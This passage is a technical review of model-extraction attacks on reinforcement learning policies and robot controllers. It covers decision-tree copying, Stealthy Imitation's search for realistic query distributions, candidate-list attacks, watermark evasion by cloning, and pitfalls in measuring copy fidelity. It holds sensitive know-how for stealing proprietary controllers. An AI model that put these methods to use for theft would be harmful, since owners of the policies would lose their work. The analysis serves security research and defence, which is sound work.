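Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copied policies into decision trees, whose safety is easier to prove than a neural network's. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests on the state, such as whether the pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right. Their method, VIPER, collects data as DAgger does, but before fitting each new tree it draws a training sample in which each state's probability is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the target's expected return from state s, and the minimum is over the actions, so the difference is how much the worst action would reduce that return. This concentrates the training on critical states. For example, VIPER draws a state in which the worst push would lose 100 points 50 times as often as one in which it would lose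 2.

| Task | Target | Target's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | Policy gradient | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| CartPole, moving to the right | Policy gradient | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

None of these trees used the target's training algorithm or its architecture, yet three matched their target's return and the fourth reached 96% of it. In Atari Pong the inputs also differed. The DQN received screen images, while the tree received a few numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes VIPER as suitable for an expert trained with any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm.

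VIPER needs an environment, live answers from the target and the target's action values, which is more access than most attackers have. For policy-gradient targets, which have no action values, it uses the logarithms of the action probabilities. Plain DAgger needs only the target's chosen action, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. Bastani and colleagues tested both methods on Atari Pong. Both produced trees with perfect scores, but DAgger's tree needed 7,967 nodes while VIPER's needed 769, so using the action values made the copy smaller but wasn't necessary for its return.

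The CartPole tree has only three nodes (one test and two possible actions), yet it scored 200 points in a version of the task that also requires the cart to move right. PPO and DQN networks can certainly both represent a policy this simple, so Chen and colleagues' mismatched copies must have failed because their training didn't find a good policy.

### Three kinds of match

A copy can match its target in the training algorithm, in the network's architecture and in whether it samples its actions. The experiments differ in all three:

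| Copy and target | Same algorithm | Same architecture | Same way of choosing actions | Copy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: PPO copy of PPO, DQN copy of DQN | Yes | Probably | Yes | Often as high as the target's |
| Chen and colleagues: PPO copy of DQN, DQN copy of PPO | No | No, with default networks | No | Rarely high |
| Chen and colleagues: PPO copy of ACER | No | Yes, with default networks | Yes | Never as high as the target's |
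| Rusu and colleagues: student of DQN, best action only | No | Yes | Yes | 78% to 148% of the target's |
| Rusu and colleagues: smaller students of DQN | No | No | Yes | 84% to 108% on average |
| Bastani and colleagues: tree from DQN, Atari Pong | No | No | Yes | 100% |
| Bastani and colleagues: tree from policy gradient, CartPole | No | No | No | 100% |

The main comparison in Chen and colleagues changes all three properties at once, so it can't show which of them caused the gap. Their ACER experiment comes closest to changing only the algorithm, but it tests only one target. The CartPole tree differs from its target in every respect and performs just as well, which refutes the claim that a copy must use the target's algorithm. Using the same algorithm could still help an attacker who has less access or who relies on GAIL.

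Evidence is mixed on whether a copy does better with its target's architecture. Zhang and colleagues extracted three image classifiers by sending them random noise, and the best copy of each had the same architecture as its target. For one target, the matched copy labelled 62.6% of test images correctly, compared with 25.1% for the better of the two mismatched copies. When they sent photographs to a different classifier, the matched copy scored 20.1%, slightly below a smaller network at 21.8% and a larger one at 21.1%. For policies, Zhuang and colleagues found that changing the copy's architecture made its return more variable.

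The way of choosing actions matters mainly for fidelity, and an attacker can change it after training with a line of code.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A fair test would train a copy for every combination of target algorithm and imitation method, with the same recordings and the same amount of practice. DQN, PPO and ACER would be suitable target algorithms. The methods could be behavioural cloning and three versions of GAIL, one for each of those algorithms.

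All the networks should have the same architecture. Each target should be tested both when it always takes its highest-scoring action and when it samples actions from its outputs, which a DQN can do with a softmax. The experimenter should try the same number of settings for every pairing of target and copying method, and choose among them using targets left out of the final comparison. Tuning each method only on its own kind of target would give it the advantage that the experiment is meant to test for.

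The experiment would compare the average return of the matched GAIL copies with that of the mismatched ones. Suppose the PPO version of GAIL earns 190 points on both PPO and DQN targets, while a weaker DQN version earns 120 on both. The matched and mismatched averages are then both 155, so the difference is zero. If each version instead earns 190 on its own kind of target and 120 on the other, the difference is 70. Chen and colleagues' descriptions fit the second pattern, and the experiment would show whether it holds when the architecture, the way of choosing actions and the tuning are equal.

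Ten targets for each of three algorithms, with two modes, four methods and five repetitions, would require 1,200 copies, which is feasible for a task as small as CartPole. Chen and colleagues had 50 shadow models per algorithm that could have served as targets. The experimenter should include every copy in the results, because keeping only the best of several cycles would hide a difference in reliability, and should measure agreement with the target as well as return. The experiment also needs at least one other task, such as Acrobot, in which longer episodes earn no extra reward.

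If the advantage of matching the target's algorithm disappears when all the targets act deterministically, it was caused by how the targets choose actions. If it remains whether they act deterministically or stochastically, the algorithm matters for GAIL. If cloning copies all three kinds of target equally well, an attacker with enough recordings doesn't need to match the target's algorithm.

A fifth method would help separate DQN's weaknesses from those of value-based learning in general. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) describes a form of adversarial imitation called ASQF, in which the discriminator becomes an estimate of the target's action values. The copy's policy follows from those values, so ASQF needs no separate reinforcement learning step that could fail.

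Even if Chen and colleagues are right, an attacker may not need their classifier. The attacker could instead run GAIL with each of the five algorithms and keep any copy that reaches the target's return. At two cycles per algorithm, this takes ten runs. An attacker who already knows the algorithm needs two, so the classifier saves eight runs per target. If a run takes about as much compute as training one of the classifier's 250 shadow models, the classifier reduces total compute only for an attacker who steals more than 30 policies for the same task.

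## Copying with no environment or with few observations

GAIL and DAgger need an environment in which the copy can act, and ordinary behavioural cloning needs recordings of the target's behaviour. The attacker in Zhuang and colleagues has neither, and can only query the target with inputs whose meaning and range it doesn't know. The attacker in Sajid and colleagues knows far more about the task, but sees only 150 of the target's actions and can't choose the states they come from.

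### Why random inputs are not enough

An attacker with query access could send the target random inputs and train a clone on its answers. An image classifier's inputs have a known range, because pixel values run from 0 to 255. A controller's inputs might be a joint angle, a motor temperature and a pressure, each on its own scale, and the attacker may not know their ranges. Sampling too narrowly leaves out most real states, so the clone never learns how the target reacts to them, while sampling too widely makes nearly every query a state that never occurs. For example, if each of 11 inputs usually lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker draws each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, only about one sample in a trillion has all 11 inputs in their usual range.

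Zhuang and colleagues therefore look for the target's usual states before they train the final copy. Their method, Stealthy Imitation, represents the current guess at those states as a diagonal Gaussian, a separate bell curve for each input with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each curve starts with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

### The search for realistic states

Each round of the search has four steps:

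1. Sample states from the current bell curves and record the target's action in each.
2. Train a clone on these pairs with the Huber loss, for one pass over the data.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the clone's actions from the target's in the sampled states.
4. Recalculate μ and σ, giving more weight to the states where the discriminator recognises the target's action most easily.

As in GAIL, the discriminator's output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the clone. If aᵢ is the target's action in state sᵢ, that state gets the weight wᵢ = −log D(sᵢ, aᵢ). Where the clone acts just like the target, D is about 0.5 and the weight is 0.69. Where the clone gets the action wrong, D can be much lower and the weight higher. GAIL uses the same quantity as a reward for the copy's actions, whereas Stealthy Imitation uses it to move the bell curves:

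μ′ = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

σ′² = Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − μ′)² / Σ wᵢ

In an example with a single-input target, the attacker has sampled the states −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The clone does well on the first three, so D is 0.5 for each. It does worse at 1, where D is 0.25, and worse still at 2, where D is 0.125. The weights are 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, or 1 : 1 : 1 : 2 : 3. The new mean is (−2 − 1 + 0 + 2 + 6) / 8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation stays at 1.41, so the next round samples further to the right. If the clone had instead done worst at both ends, with weights of 3 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 3, the mean would have stayed at 0 and the standard deviation would have grown to 1.70.

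A round uses 100,000 queries, or proportionally more when the average σ is above 1, because a clone needs more examples to cover a wider range. Before steps 3 and 4, the program discards every pair in which any part of the target's action is exactly −1 or 1, the limits of the action range. Zhuang and colleagues reason that controllers rarely use full force in normal operation, so such actions suggest an unrealistic state. The rule would hinder an attacker whose target routinely uses full force.

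In every round, the program trains a separate clone from fresh random weights on the same number of pairs and measures the clone's error on held-out pairs. The last round's distribution isn't necessarily the best, so the program keeps the one on which this error was *highest*. When the search budget runs out, the attacker uses a reserve of one million queries on that distribution and trains the final copy from scratch.

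### Why difficulty points to realistic states

Zhuang and colleagues choose the states that are hardest to imitate because they hypothesise that the target's behaviour is complex in the kinds of state it met during training and simpler elsewhere. The behaviour is probably simpler elsewhere because each of their target networks ends in a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the inputs are far larger than normal, the numbers that reach the tanh are usually large too, so the action stays at one of the limits, and a clone can easily learn a constant. A very narrow distribution of states is also easy to imitate, because the target's action hardly changes between nearly identical states.

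To test the hypothesis, Zhuang and colleagues built 600 input distributions for each of three simulated robots by shifting the centre of the real distribution by up to four standard deviations in each input. They trained a clone on 100,000 queries from each distribution, then compared the clone's held-out error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution was from the real one. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that error always rose as the distribution got closer to the real one. The correlations were −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for HalfCheetah.

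That strongly supports using difficulty to find the right centre. But all 600 distributions had the correct standard deviations, so the test doesn't show that difficulty also identifies the right width, which the attacker has to find as well. Width matters less, though, since in another experiment small errors in σ reduced the copy's return less than errors in μ did.

The signal would also be weak for a target that is equally easy to imitate everywhere, such as a controller whose action is a linear function of its inputs. All the weights would be about equal, and the bell curves would barely move. An attacker would need realistic states less, since a clone of the right form could learn such a rule from almost any inputs.

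### Results on simulated walkers

The three robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, and its target policy takes 11 numbers as input, while the Walker2D and HalfCheetah targets take 17 each. The table gives the copies' mean return ratios over five random seeds and the spread between seeds.

| Total queries | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 54.9% ± 34.3 | 31.9% ± 26.4 | 31.0% ± 6.7 |
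| 5 million | 97.9% ± 0.6 | 36.2% ± 23.3 | 40.1% ± 7.7 |
| 10 million | 96.3% ± 0.8 | 96.8% ± 1.1 | 39.8% ± 3.2 |
| 25 million | 91.5% ± 11.5 | 98.3% ± 3.2 | 66.0% ± 9.7 |
| 50 million | 97.0% ± 1.9 | 96.6% ± 6.4 | 63.7% ± 11.9 |

An attacker who knows nothing about the robot can therefore earn almost the full return in Hopper after 5 million queries and in Walker2D after 10 million. Further queries add almost nothing. HalfCheetah is much harder, and its result depends heavily on the seed. Another run in the same paper reached only 47% with 50 million queries.

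The distances between the estimated and real distributions suggest why. The paper's KL distances are evidently averaged over the inputs, since a shift of three standard deviations gives 4.5 whether the target has 12 inputs or 25. On this scale, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation in every input. The search reduced the distance from 2.68 to 0.51 for Hopper and from 3.87 to 0.68 for Walker2D. For HalfCheetah, it reduced the distance from 19.55 to 4.74, which still corresponds to a shift of about three standard deviations in every input. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far from the real distribution the search can start before it fails.

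A diagonal Gaussian doesn't match the distribution of real states. In a walking robot, the angle of one joint depends on the angles of the others, and many inputs have lopsided or double-peaked distributions. Zhuang and colleagues also tried a full Gaussian, which can represent correlations between inputs, but the copies tended to earn less reward and their results varied more. With 17 inputs, a full Gaussian has 170 numbers to estimate, while a diagonal one has 34.

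### What the baselines show

No earlier method worked without knowledge of the input range, so Zhuang and colleagues adapted two simple alternatives. One draws queries from a fixed normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 and trains a copy on the policy's answers. In Hopper with 5 million queries, the best of the three settings reached 70%, compared with 97% for Stealthy Imitation, and it soon fell below 25% as the budget grew. A standard deviation of 1 did well in Hopper at 35 million queries but not consistently across budgets.

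The other baseline is data-free model extraction (DFME), a method for stealing image classifiers. It trains a generator network to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. DFME failed on all three robots, even after Zhuang and colleagues changed the generator's output layer and widened its starting range. They explain that two networks disagree on an almost endless supply of individual inputs, so the generator can keep finding them without leaving the region where it began. Stealthy Imitation moves a whole distribution at once, so one odd input has little influence.

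These baselines are weak because none of them can find the right range. A more informative comparison gave the attacker a Gaussian fitted to the real states, and plain cloning then copied the targets without any search. A competitor who makes similar robots, or an engineer who recognises the sensors, could guess such a distribution and skip most of the method.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When they removed the discriminator and used the clone's error as the weight, the search approached the real distribution more slowly. Removing the extra queries for wide distributions caused the estimate for Hopper to drift and the return to fall sharply.

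### The robot arm and the sliding object

A second set of experiments used policies for the Franka Emika Panda robot arm. Independent contributors had trained the policies and posted them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The arm was simulated, although Zhuang and colleagues call this "real-world robot policy stealing".

The usual starting point was already close to the real states on these tasks, so the experiments made the search harder by starting it three standard deviations from the true centre of every input. But they kept the true standard deviations, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The experiments therefore test whether the search can correct a misplaced centre when the standard deviations are already right.

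The table shows the results after 50 million queries, with return ratios measured from the floor of −50:

| Task | Return ratio, 1 million queries reserved | Return ratio, 3 million reserved | Final distance, 3 million reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: move the hand to a point | 100.1% ± 0.1 | 100.0% ± 0.1 | 2.24 |
| PickAndPlace: carry an object to a point | 41.4% ± 11.2 | 80.3% ± 8.8 | 1.91 |
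| Slide: push an object so that it slides to a target | 21.1% ± 3.6 | 23.2% ± 4.1 | 1.30 |

A larger reserve seems to help in PickAndPlace, but the estimated distribution was also closer in those runs (1.91 rather than 2.48), so the extra training data may explain only part of the gain. With one million reserved, the ratio was 70% after 10 million queries and 41% after 50 million, even though the estimated distribution was equally close both times, so the results of the final round of cloning must vary considerably on their own.

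Surprisingly, Slide had the best estimate of the real states but the worst copy, which scored about −41 against the target's −12. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this is because the arm acts mainly at the start of an episode and then waits for the object to arrive. If the push takes 5 steps out of 50, no action is useful in nine-tenths of the realistic states, so a clone can have a low average error and still get the push wrong. The arm also can't correct a bad push once the object is sliding, so u, the loss from a single wrong action in Ross and colleagues' bound, is large.

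VIPER's focus on critical states would help with this problem, but it needs the target's action values, which the attacker in Stealthy Imitation never sees. Difficulty of imitation is a poor substitute because it shows where the target's behaviour is complicated, and behaviour can be complicated in states that matter little to the return.

### Copies with a different architecture

In the main experiments, the copies had the same architecture as the target, with three layers of 256 units each. To check how much this helped, Zhuang and colleagues repeated the MuJoCo attacks with copies of 4, 6 and 10 layers, and with three-layer copies that had 128 units per layer.

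The search moved towards the real states in much the same way with every architecture, although in Walker2D the program did not always select a good distribution from those it had tried. The returns varied more between architectures, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to compounding error. The main results therefore come from a favourable case. An attacker without a simulator would also find it hard to tell a good copy from a bad one, because held-out error doesn't predict which copy will fall over.

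### Time and queries

Zhuang and colleagues trained the Hopper and HalfCheetah targets in about 12 hours each on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and Walker2D in up to two days. Stealthy Imitation took less than two hours on each target, whatever the query budget, because the final copy learns only from the best distribution. Random sampling took between 1 and 12 hours because it trained on every answer. The Panda attacks took about four hours for each budget tested.

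These times are for a target that answers as fast as the attacker's own hardware can run it. A controller that answered 100 queries per second would take 28 hours to answer 10 million queries and nearly six days to answer 50 million. The owner would also have that long to notice the attack, and could respond to out-of-range inputs with random actions, a countermeasure that Zhuang and colleagues tested successfully.

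The comparison with training time is also unfair to the attack in one respect, because the attacker has no environment or reward and so could not have trained a policy. The estimated distribution may also reveal what kinds of sensor the owner uses. If the owner later updates the policy without changing the range of states it trains on, the attacker can reuse the distribution to copy the new version without repeating the search.

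### Choosing from a list of possible controllers

The attack by Sajid and colleagues starts from knowledge of the task. The attacker knows the architecture and the range of the weights, and has estimates of the return with an error of at most m. The attack also assumes that training stopped at a critical point, where the slope of the expected return with respect to every weight is zero. An attacker who can list all such points therefore knows that the target is near one of them.

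The offline phase makes the list before the attacker has seen the target act:

1. Take a grid of points covering the allowed weights. At each point, estimate the return, increase one weight by a small step c, and estimate it again to find the slope. Repeat for every weight.
2. Fit a formula to the slopes so that the program can estimate them between grid points.
3. Use a constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of conditions, to find weights where every estimated slope is close enough to zero. Each new solution must be at least a distance b from all the earlier ones. Stop when no more exist.

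(The printed formula for the third step joins the distance conditions with "or", which would let a new solution sit right beside an old one. The explanation and the proof both require "and".)

The threshold for treating a slope as zero depends on the possible error in the slopes. Sajid and colleagues bound this error with the sum of four terms, which account for the size of the step c, the noise in the estimated returns, the misfit of the formula and the gaps in the grid. The noise term is 2m/c, where m is the error in the estimated returns. With their step of 0.05, this term is 40m, so even a small error makes the test much looser and the list longer. A bigger step would reduce the noise term but give a cruder estimate of the slope. They do not say how large m was in their experiments.

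In the online phase, each time the attacker sees the target act, it computes what every candidate would have done in the same state and discards those whose action differs from the target's by more than a threshold ψ.

Sajid and colleagues first tested this on an inverted pendulum controller trained with PPO. The offline phase produced 2,047 candidates, 5 of which were within the guaranteed distance of the true weights. They then ran the online phase 25 times from different starting positions, with 150 observations per run. Each run left between 1 and 13 candidates, with an average of 4.24. On mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the online phase reduced 9,136 candidates to an average of 6.13.

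So few observations can be enough because the attacker only uses them to choose among 2,047 candidates, which takes the equivalent of 11 yes-or-no answers. Most of the information here comes from the attacker's knowledge of the task, whereas behavioural cloning has to learn the whole policy from its data.

### A guarantee for every state

No other attack in the main papers comes with a promise about states that nobody has observed. The argument takes three steps. The solver leaves no critical point further than b from a candidate, so some candidate's weights θ̂ lie within b of the target's weights θ. Changing the weights by a given distance changes the action by at most G times that distance, where G is a constant. And the attacker chooses b to be no larger than ψ/G. For every state s, therefore:

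|target's action − candidate's action| ≤ G · |θ − θ̂| ≤ G · b ≤ ψ

In the pendulum experiment, b was 0.02 and ψ was 0.04, so G could be at most 2. The observations cannot eliminate this good candidate, because its action is always within the threshold.

The attacker can't tell from the guarantee which survivor is the good one. In one mountain car run, three candidates survived. When Sajid and colleagues sampled states from the whole task, two stayed below the threshold, but the third exceeded it in states the target had not visited. An attacker who wants to predict the target's next action can at least check whether the survivors agree, and trust the prediction only where they do.

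The thresholds also differ in strictness. If the tasks use the standard limits, with torques between −2 and 2 for the pendulum and forces between −1 and 1 for the car, ψ is 1% of the range for the pendulum and 28% for the car. A candidate could push noticeably harder than the mountain car target in every state and still pass. Sajid and colleagues report no returns, so it is unclear how well such a candidate would perform the task.

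Several assumptions behind the proof are doubtful in practice. It assumes that training ends with slopes of zero, but programmers usually stop after a set number of steps, when the slopes may be small but not zero. Sajid and colleagues estimated G and the other constants from samples, which can miss the worst case. The proof also requires the action to vary smoothly with the weights, but the paper describes its networks as built from ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner at zero. The experimental results matched the theory, with a largest sampled error of 0.037 for the best pendulum candidate, but a real attacker could not check this.

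### Why the list gets too long

The pendulum controller has three inputs, one output and only 11 parameters in three layers, so its hidden layers must have one unit and two units. A grid with just three values per parameter has 3¹¹ = 177,147 points. Each point needs 12 estimates of the return, so the whole grid needs about 2.1 million, which is feasible. The default CartPole networks have two hidden layers of 64 units and 4,610 parameters, and the same grid for them would have more than 10²¹⁹⁹ points.

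Even the mountain car network looks too big for a grid over its weights. It has about 235 parameters by the paper's way of counting layers, so a grid with only two values per weight would have around 5 × 10⁷⁰ points. Sajid and colleagues must have sampled the weights far more sparsely, and they don't explain how they kept the error from the gaps in the grid small enough for the guarantee to hold.

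Equivalent networks make the list of candidates longer. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the policy unchanged, so a critical point in such a network is part of a continuous line of critical points, and the solver has to place candidates all along that line. Many of the 2,047 pendulum candidates may be the same controller with different weights. A method could merge these duplicates by comparing the candidates' actions, but it would still need a way to search the weights of a large network.

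### Larger robot policies

Robot makers increasingly use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short series of movements. Most learn largely from human demonstrations, so they are not strictly deep reinforcement learning policies, but an attacker could try to copy them in the same ways. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how owners offer such models, either through an online interface or as a sealed package on the customer's premises. In both cases the customer can query the model but cannot see its weights.

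Liu and colleagues consider two ways a dishonest customer can misuse access to a model service. The customer can pass the service off as its own, which needs no training, or collect the model's outputs and train a student on them. They treat training a student as more expensive, because the attacker has to pay for data and computing and may end up with a less capable policy. They trained students by behavioural cloning from two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, to test whether a hidden ownership mark would carry over. The mark did not carry over, so an attacker can evade it by cloning. The experiment was not designed to measure how much data and computing a student would need to match its teacher.

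Stealthy Imitation would not transfer easily to these models. Zhuang and colleagues excluded policies that take images because the range of pixel values is already known. But an attacker who knows the range still couldn't produce a realistic image of a kitchen, for example, by drawing each pixel from its own normal distribution. Collecting photographs or film of similar scenes would work better. Queries would also be slower, and at ten answers per second, 50 million would take 58 days.

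The outputs are also difficult to copy, because a VLA model of the kind Liu and colleagues study turns random noise into movements and so can respond to the same scene in several ways. A student trained with the Huber loss would tend to blend these responses, so the attacker would need a student that can also represent several of them. But the attacker doesn't have to copy every number the model outputs. A model may output 32 at each step, of which a single-arm robot uses only 7.

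Copying a policy is harder for someone who can only watch the robot. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* notes that an auditor's camera records the robot's movement but not its motor commands, and that the movement also depends on inertia, friction and other physics the observer doesn't know. A copier would have to infer the commands from the video before cloning the policy.

An attacker who wants to disrupt a robot may not need a copy of its policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a substitute policy can work even when the substitute was trained on behaviour from a different controller than the one being attacked. Resemblance alone is weak evidence that a vision-language-action (VLA) model was stolen, since different policies can succeed at the same task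 in very similar ways, according to *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

*AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) is a doctoral thesis from an industry programme at Bosch. Its only chapter on control policies covers Stealthy Imitation. The other chapters cover medical models that process images and text, image classifiers, and the hidden instructions given to language models.

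## What a matching reward shows and what other tests add

A thief who only wants a working policy can judge a copy by its return. If the target and the copy both average 200 points in CartPole, the theft has succeeded. Researchers often take the same result as evidence for a much stronger claim, that the copy behaves like its target. A matching return supports that claim only if a policy that wasn't copied from the target would be unlikely to reach the same return.

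### Earning the maximum without copying

In CartPole, a policy can earn the maximum reward without any training. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, generated 10,000 networks for each task and architecture by drawing every weight at random from a normal distribution, and ran each network for 20 episodes. The simplest networks had no hidden layer and, for CartPole, only eight weights. More than 3% of these averaged above 195 out of a possible 200 points, and an average of 195 is the usual standard for solving the task.

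If a share p of random networks succeeds, the chance that at least one of N networks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.03, someone who has never seen the target needs about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses succeed with 95% probability. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is trivial. They used 200-step episodes, as Chen and colleagues did. The share of successful networks may be lower in the 500-step version that Behzadan and Hsu used.

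Other small tasks are harder to solve by guessing. The table gives average scores for random networks without hidden layers.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Score reached by the top 0.1% | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −80.5 | −75.6 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −144.2 | −120.2 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −916.7 | −811.6 |

In Acrobot, the best random network scored about the same as the trained target that Ho and Ermon copied, which averaged −75, although the two experiments may have used different versions of the task. In Pendulum, no random network came close to a good score, so matching a good target there would show that the attacker's training had worked. It wouldn't show that the attacker had copied the target, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a good policy.

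A return measured in CartPole also covers few situations. According to the task description in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), every episode starts with all four inputs between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole is within 3 degrees of upright. A competent policy then keeps it close to upright. Two policies could push in opposite directions when the pole leans 10 degrees and still both score the maximum, because neither lets it lean that far. Starting some episodes with the pole at 10 degrees would be an easy way to find such differences.

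### Trying until the score is right

The attack by Chen and colleagues trains new copies until one reaches the target's return. If each training run has a 30% chance of producing such a copy, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). The 83% figure applies to an attacker who can do five runs and measure each copy's return. An attacker who can do only one run, or who can't tell a good copy from a bad one, has a 30% chance of success. Researchers should therefore report the result of every run, not just the copy they kept.

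Repeated attempts also favour lucky copies. A CartPole copy that scores 200 points in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest has a true average of 190, but it has a 43% chance of scoring 200 in every episode of an eight-episode test. If an attacker trains five equally flawed copies, the chance that at least one gets a perfect test score is 94%. The attacker would then stop, believing that this copy matched a target that always scores 200. Testing the chosen copy again on new episodes would remove this bias, because those episodes played no part in choosing it.

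Policies like this imaginary one are common in CartPole. Oller and colleagues found that random networks with mid-range average returns usually did well in some episodes and badly in others, depending on the starting state. An average return of 190 could therefore come from a policy that always drops the pole near the end or from one that occasionally drops it early. On a real robot, this difference could matter more than the average.

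In their introduction, Chen and colleagues claim "100% of performance accuracy" for "various tasks and algorithms". The 100% comes from the PPO copy that succeeded on its second attempt in CartPole, a very easy task. They measured the copies' returns only in CartPole, so the figure is not an average over several tasks. The paper's plots of 30 repeated runs are more informative because they include the failures.

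### How the floor changes the ratio

The return ratio introduces a further choice, the score that counts as zero. If t is the target's return, c the copy's and f the floor, then:

return ratio = (c − f) / (t − f) = 1 − (t − c) / (t − f)

In the second form, a lower floor makes the denominator larger but doesn't change the gap between target and copy, t − c. Any copy that scores below its target therefore looks better.

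In the robot-arm task PickAndPlace, the target's average return was −7. Zhuang and colleagues report a ratio of about 70% for one set of copies, which corresponds to an average return of −20 with their floor of −50. Lowering the floor to −100 would raise the ratio for the same copies to 86%. The increase is larger for worse copies. In Slide, where the target averaged −12 and the copies about −41, the same change would raise the ratio from 23% to 67%.

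For their walking robots, Zhuang and colleagues used no floor, which is equivalent to a floor of zero. This is reasonable because copies that learned from no queries earned only 6% of the target's return in Hopper, 3% in Walker2D and 0% in HalfCheetah. If researchers publish the returns of the target, the copy and a random policy, readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

### Too few copies and too few episodes

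An experiment's result depends partly on chance, because episodes have different starting states and each copy's training begins from random weights. Running more episodes gives a more precise score for one copy, but only training more copies shows how reliably the attack works. Zhuang and colleagues trained five copies per setting and tested each on eight episodes.

After 50 million queries on HalfCheetah, five copies averaged 63.7%, while a separate test of a defence gave 47%. If the 11.9-point spread among the five copies is a standard deviation, 47% is 1.4 standard deviations below the average, which is not unusual for a single run. But a reader who saw only the lower figure would think the attack much less effective. Even the average of five is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 79%.

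An average can also describe none of the copies well. In Hopper, the average ratio was above 97% with 20 million and 30 million queries but 91.5% with 25 million, where the spread was 11.5 points. Four copies near 97% and one near 70% would give roughly those figures. If so, the typical copy was as good with 25 million queries as with 20 million or 30 million, and one run went wrong.

Studies of ordinary reinforcement learning have the same weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines published comparisons that used 5, 10 or 20 training runs per algorithm. To see how much a result could change by chance, the researchers drew 100,000 random sets of the same size from 100 runs of an algorithm and calculated each set's median score. Some published scores were far above or below the expected median. The uncertainty was still considerable with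 50 runs.

The paper recommends reporting confidence intervals and finds that the interquartile mean, the average after removing the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, is much less uncertain than the median. For model extraction, this statistic would describe the typical copy well, but it could hide an occasional failure like the probable one in Hopper. Plotting every copy's score would show both the typical result and any such failures.

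### When the attacker can't measure return

Zhuang and colleagues could calculate these ratios because they had the simulators. The attacker they describe has no simulator, so if a training run went wrong, as probably happened in Hopper, the attacker could not tell from the attack itself. The attacker could repeat the training to make more copies, but would have no scores for choosing the best one.

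The attack relies instead on the difference between the copy's actions and the target's. A small difference doesn't guarantee a similar return, but comparing actions directly measures whether two policies make the same choices, which comparing returns can't do.

### Comparing actions in the same states

Chen and colleagues tested fidelity by giving two policies the same states and sampling 100 actions from each policy in every state. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of action frequencies were. They compared the target with itself, with its copy and with a shadow model trained from scratch using the target's algorithm.

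For PPO, the divergence between the copy and the target was below 0.05 in 97% of states. Comparing the target with itself gave similar results, with some divergence only because the target samples its actions. The DQN target is deterministic, so its divergence from itself was always zero. Its copy also matched it closely, but Chen and colleagues give no percentage.

The shadow models often chose very different actions from the target, even though they had learned the same task with the same algorithm. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the copies imitated their targets, because it shows that policies can perform well on CartPole without acting alike.

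The threshold of 0.05 is fairly lenient. Chen and colleagues add the two terms of the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of averaging them as usual, which doubles the result. Even so, if the target pushes right 61% of the time in some state and the copy 39% of the time, the divergence is 0.049 with natural logarithms, so the state counts as a match even though the two policies prefer opposite actions. The copy may have been much closer than the threshold requires, but the 97% figure alone doesn't show this.

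Chen and colleagues appear to give the 97% figure for both comparisons, which is also puzzling for the comparison of the target with itself. With two possible actions and 100 samples per policy, chance alone should push the divergence above 0.05 in fewer than 1% of states. Either the figure applies only to the copy, or they collected the samples differently from how they describe.

In the introduction, Chen and colleagues describe this result as "97% of behavior fidelity", again for various tasks and algorithms. But the measurement comes from a PPO policy in CartPole, and it does not mean that the copy chose the same action 97% of the time. Even if it did, the copy would have chosen a different action in six states of a 200-step episode, and they do not report whether a wrong action in those states would make the pole fall.

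They also don't explain where the test states came from. If they came from the target's episodes, the test would miss disagreements in states that only the copy reaches. Testing on states from both policies' episodes would be a simple improvement.

The attacker in the same paper couldn't run this test, because someone who only watches the target won't see exactly the same state 100 times. An owner could run it, and so could an attacker who can submit states directly.

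### Perfect agreement that ends when the task changes

Policies that agree completely on one task may disagree when the task changes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrated this with a simulated taxi that must pick up passengers and deliver them before it runs out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state of the task. They then trained 100 networks on these records by behavioural cloning, varying only the random seed.

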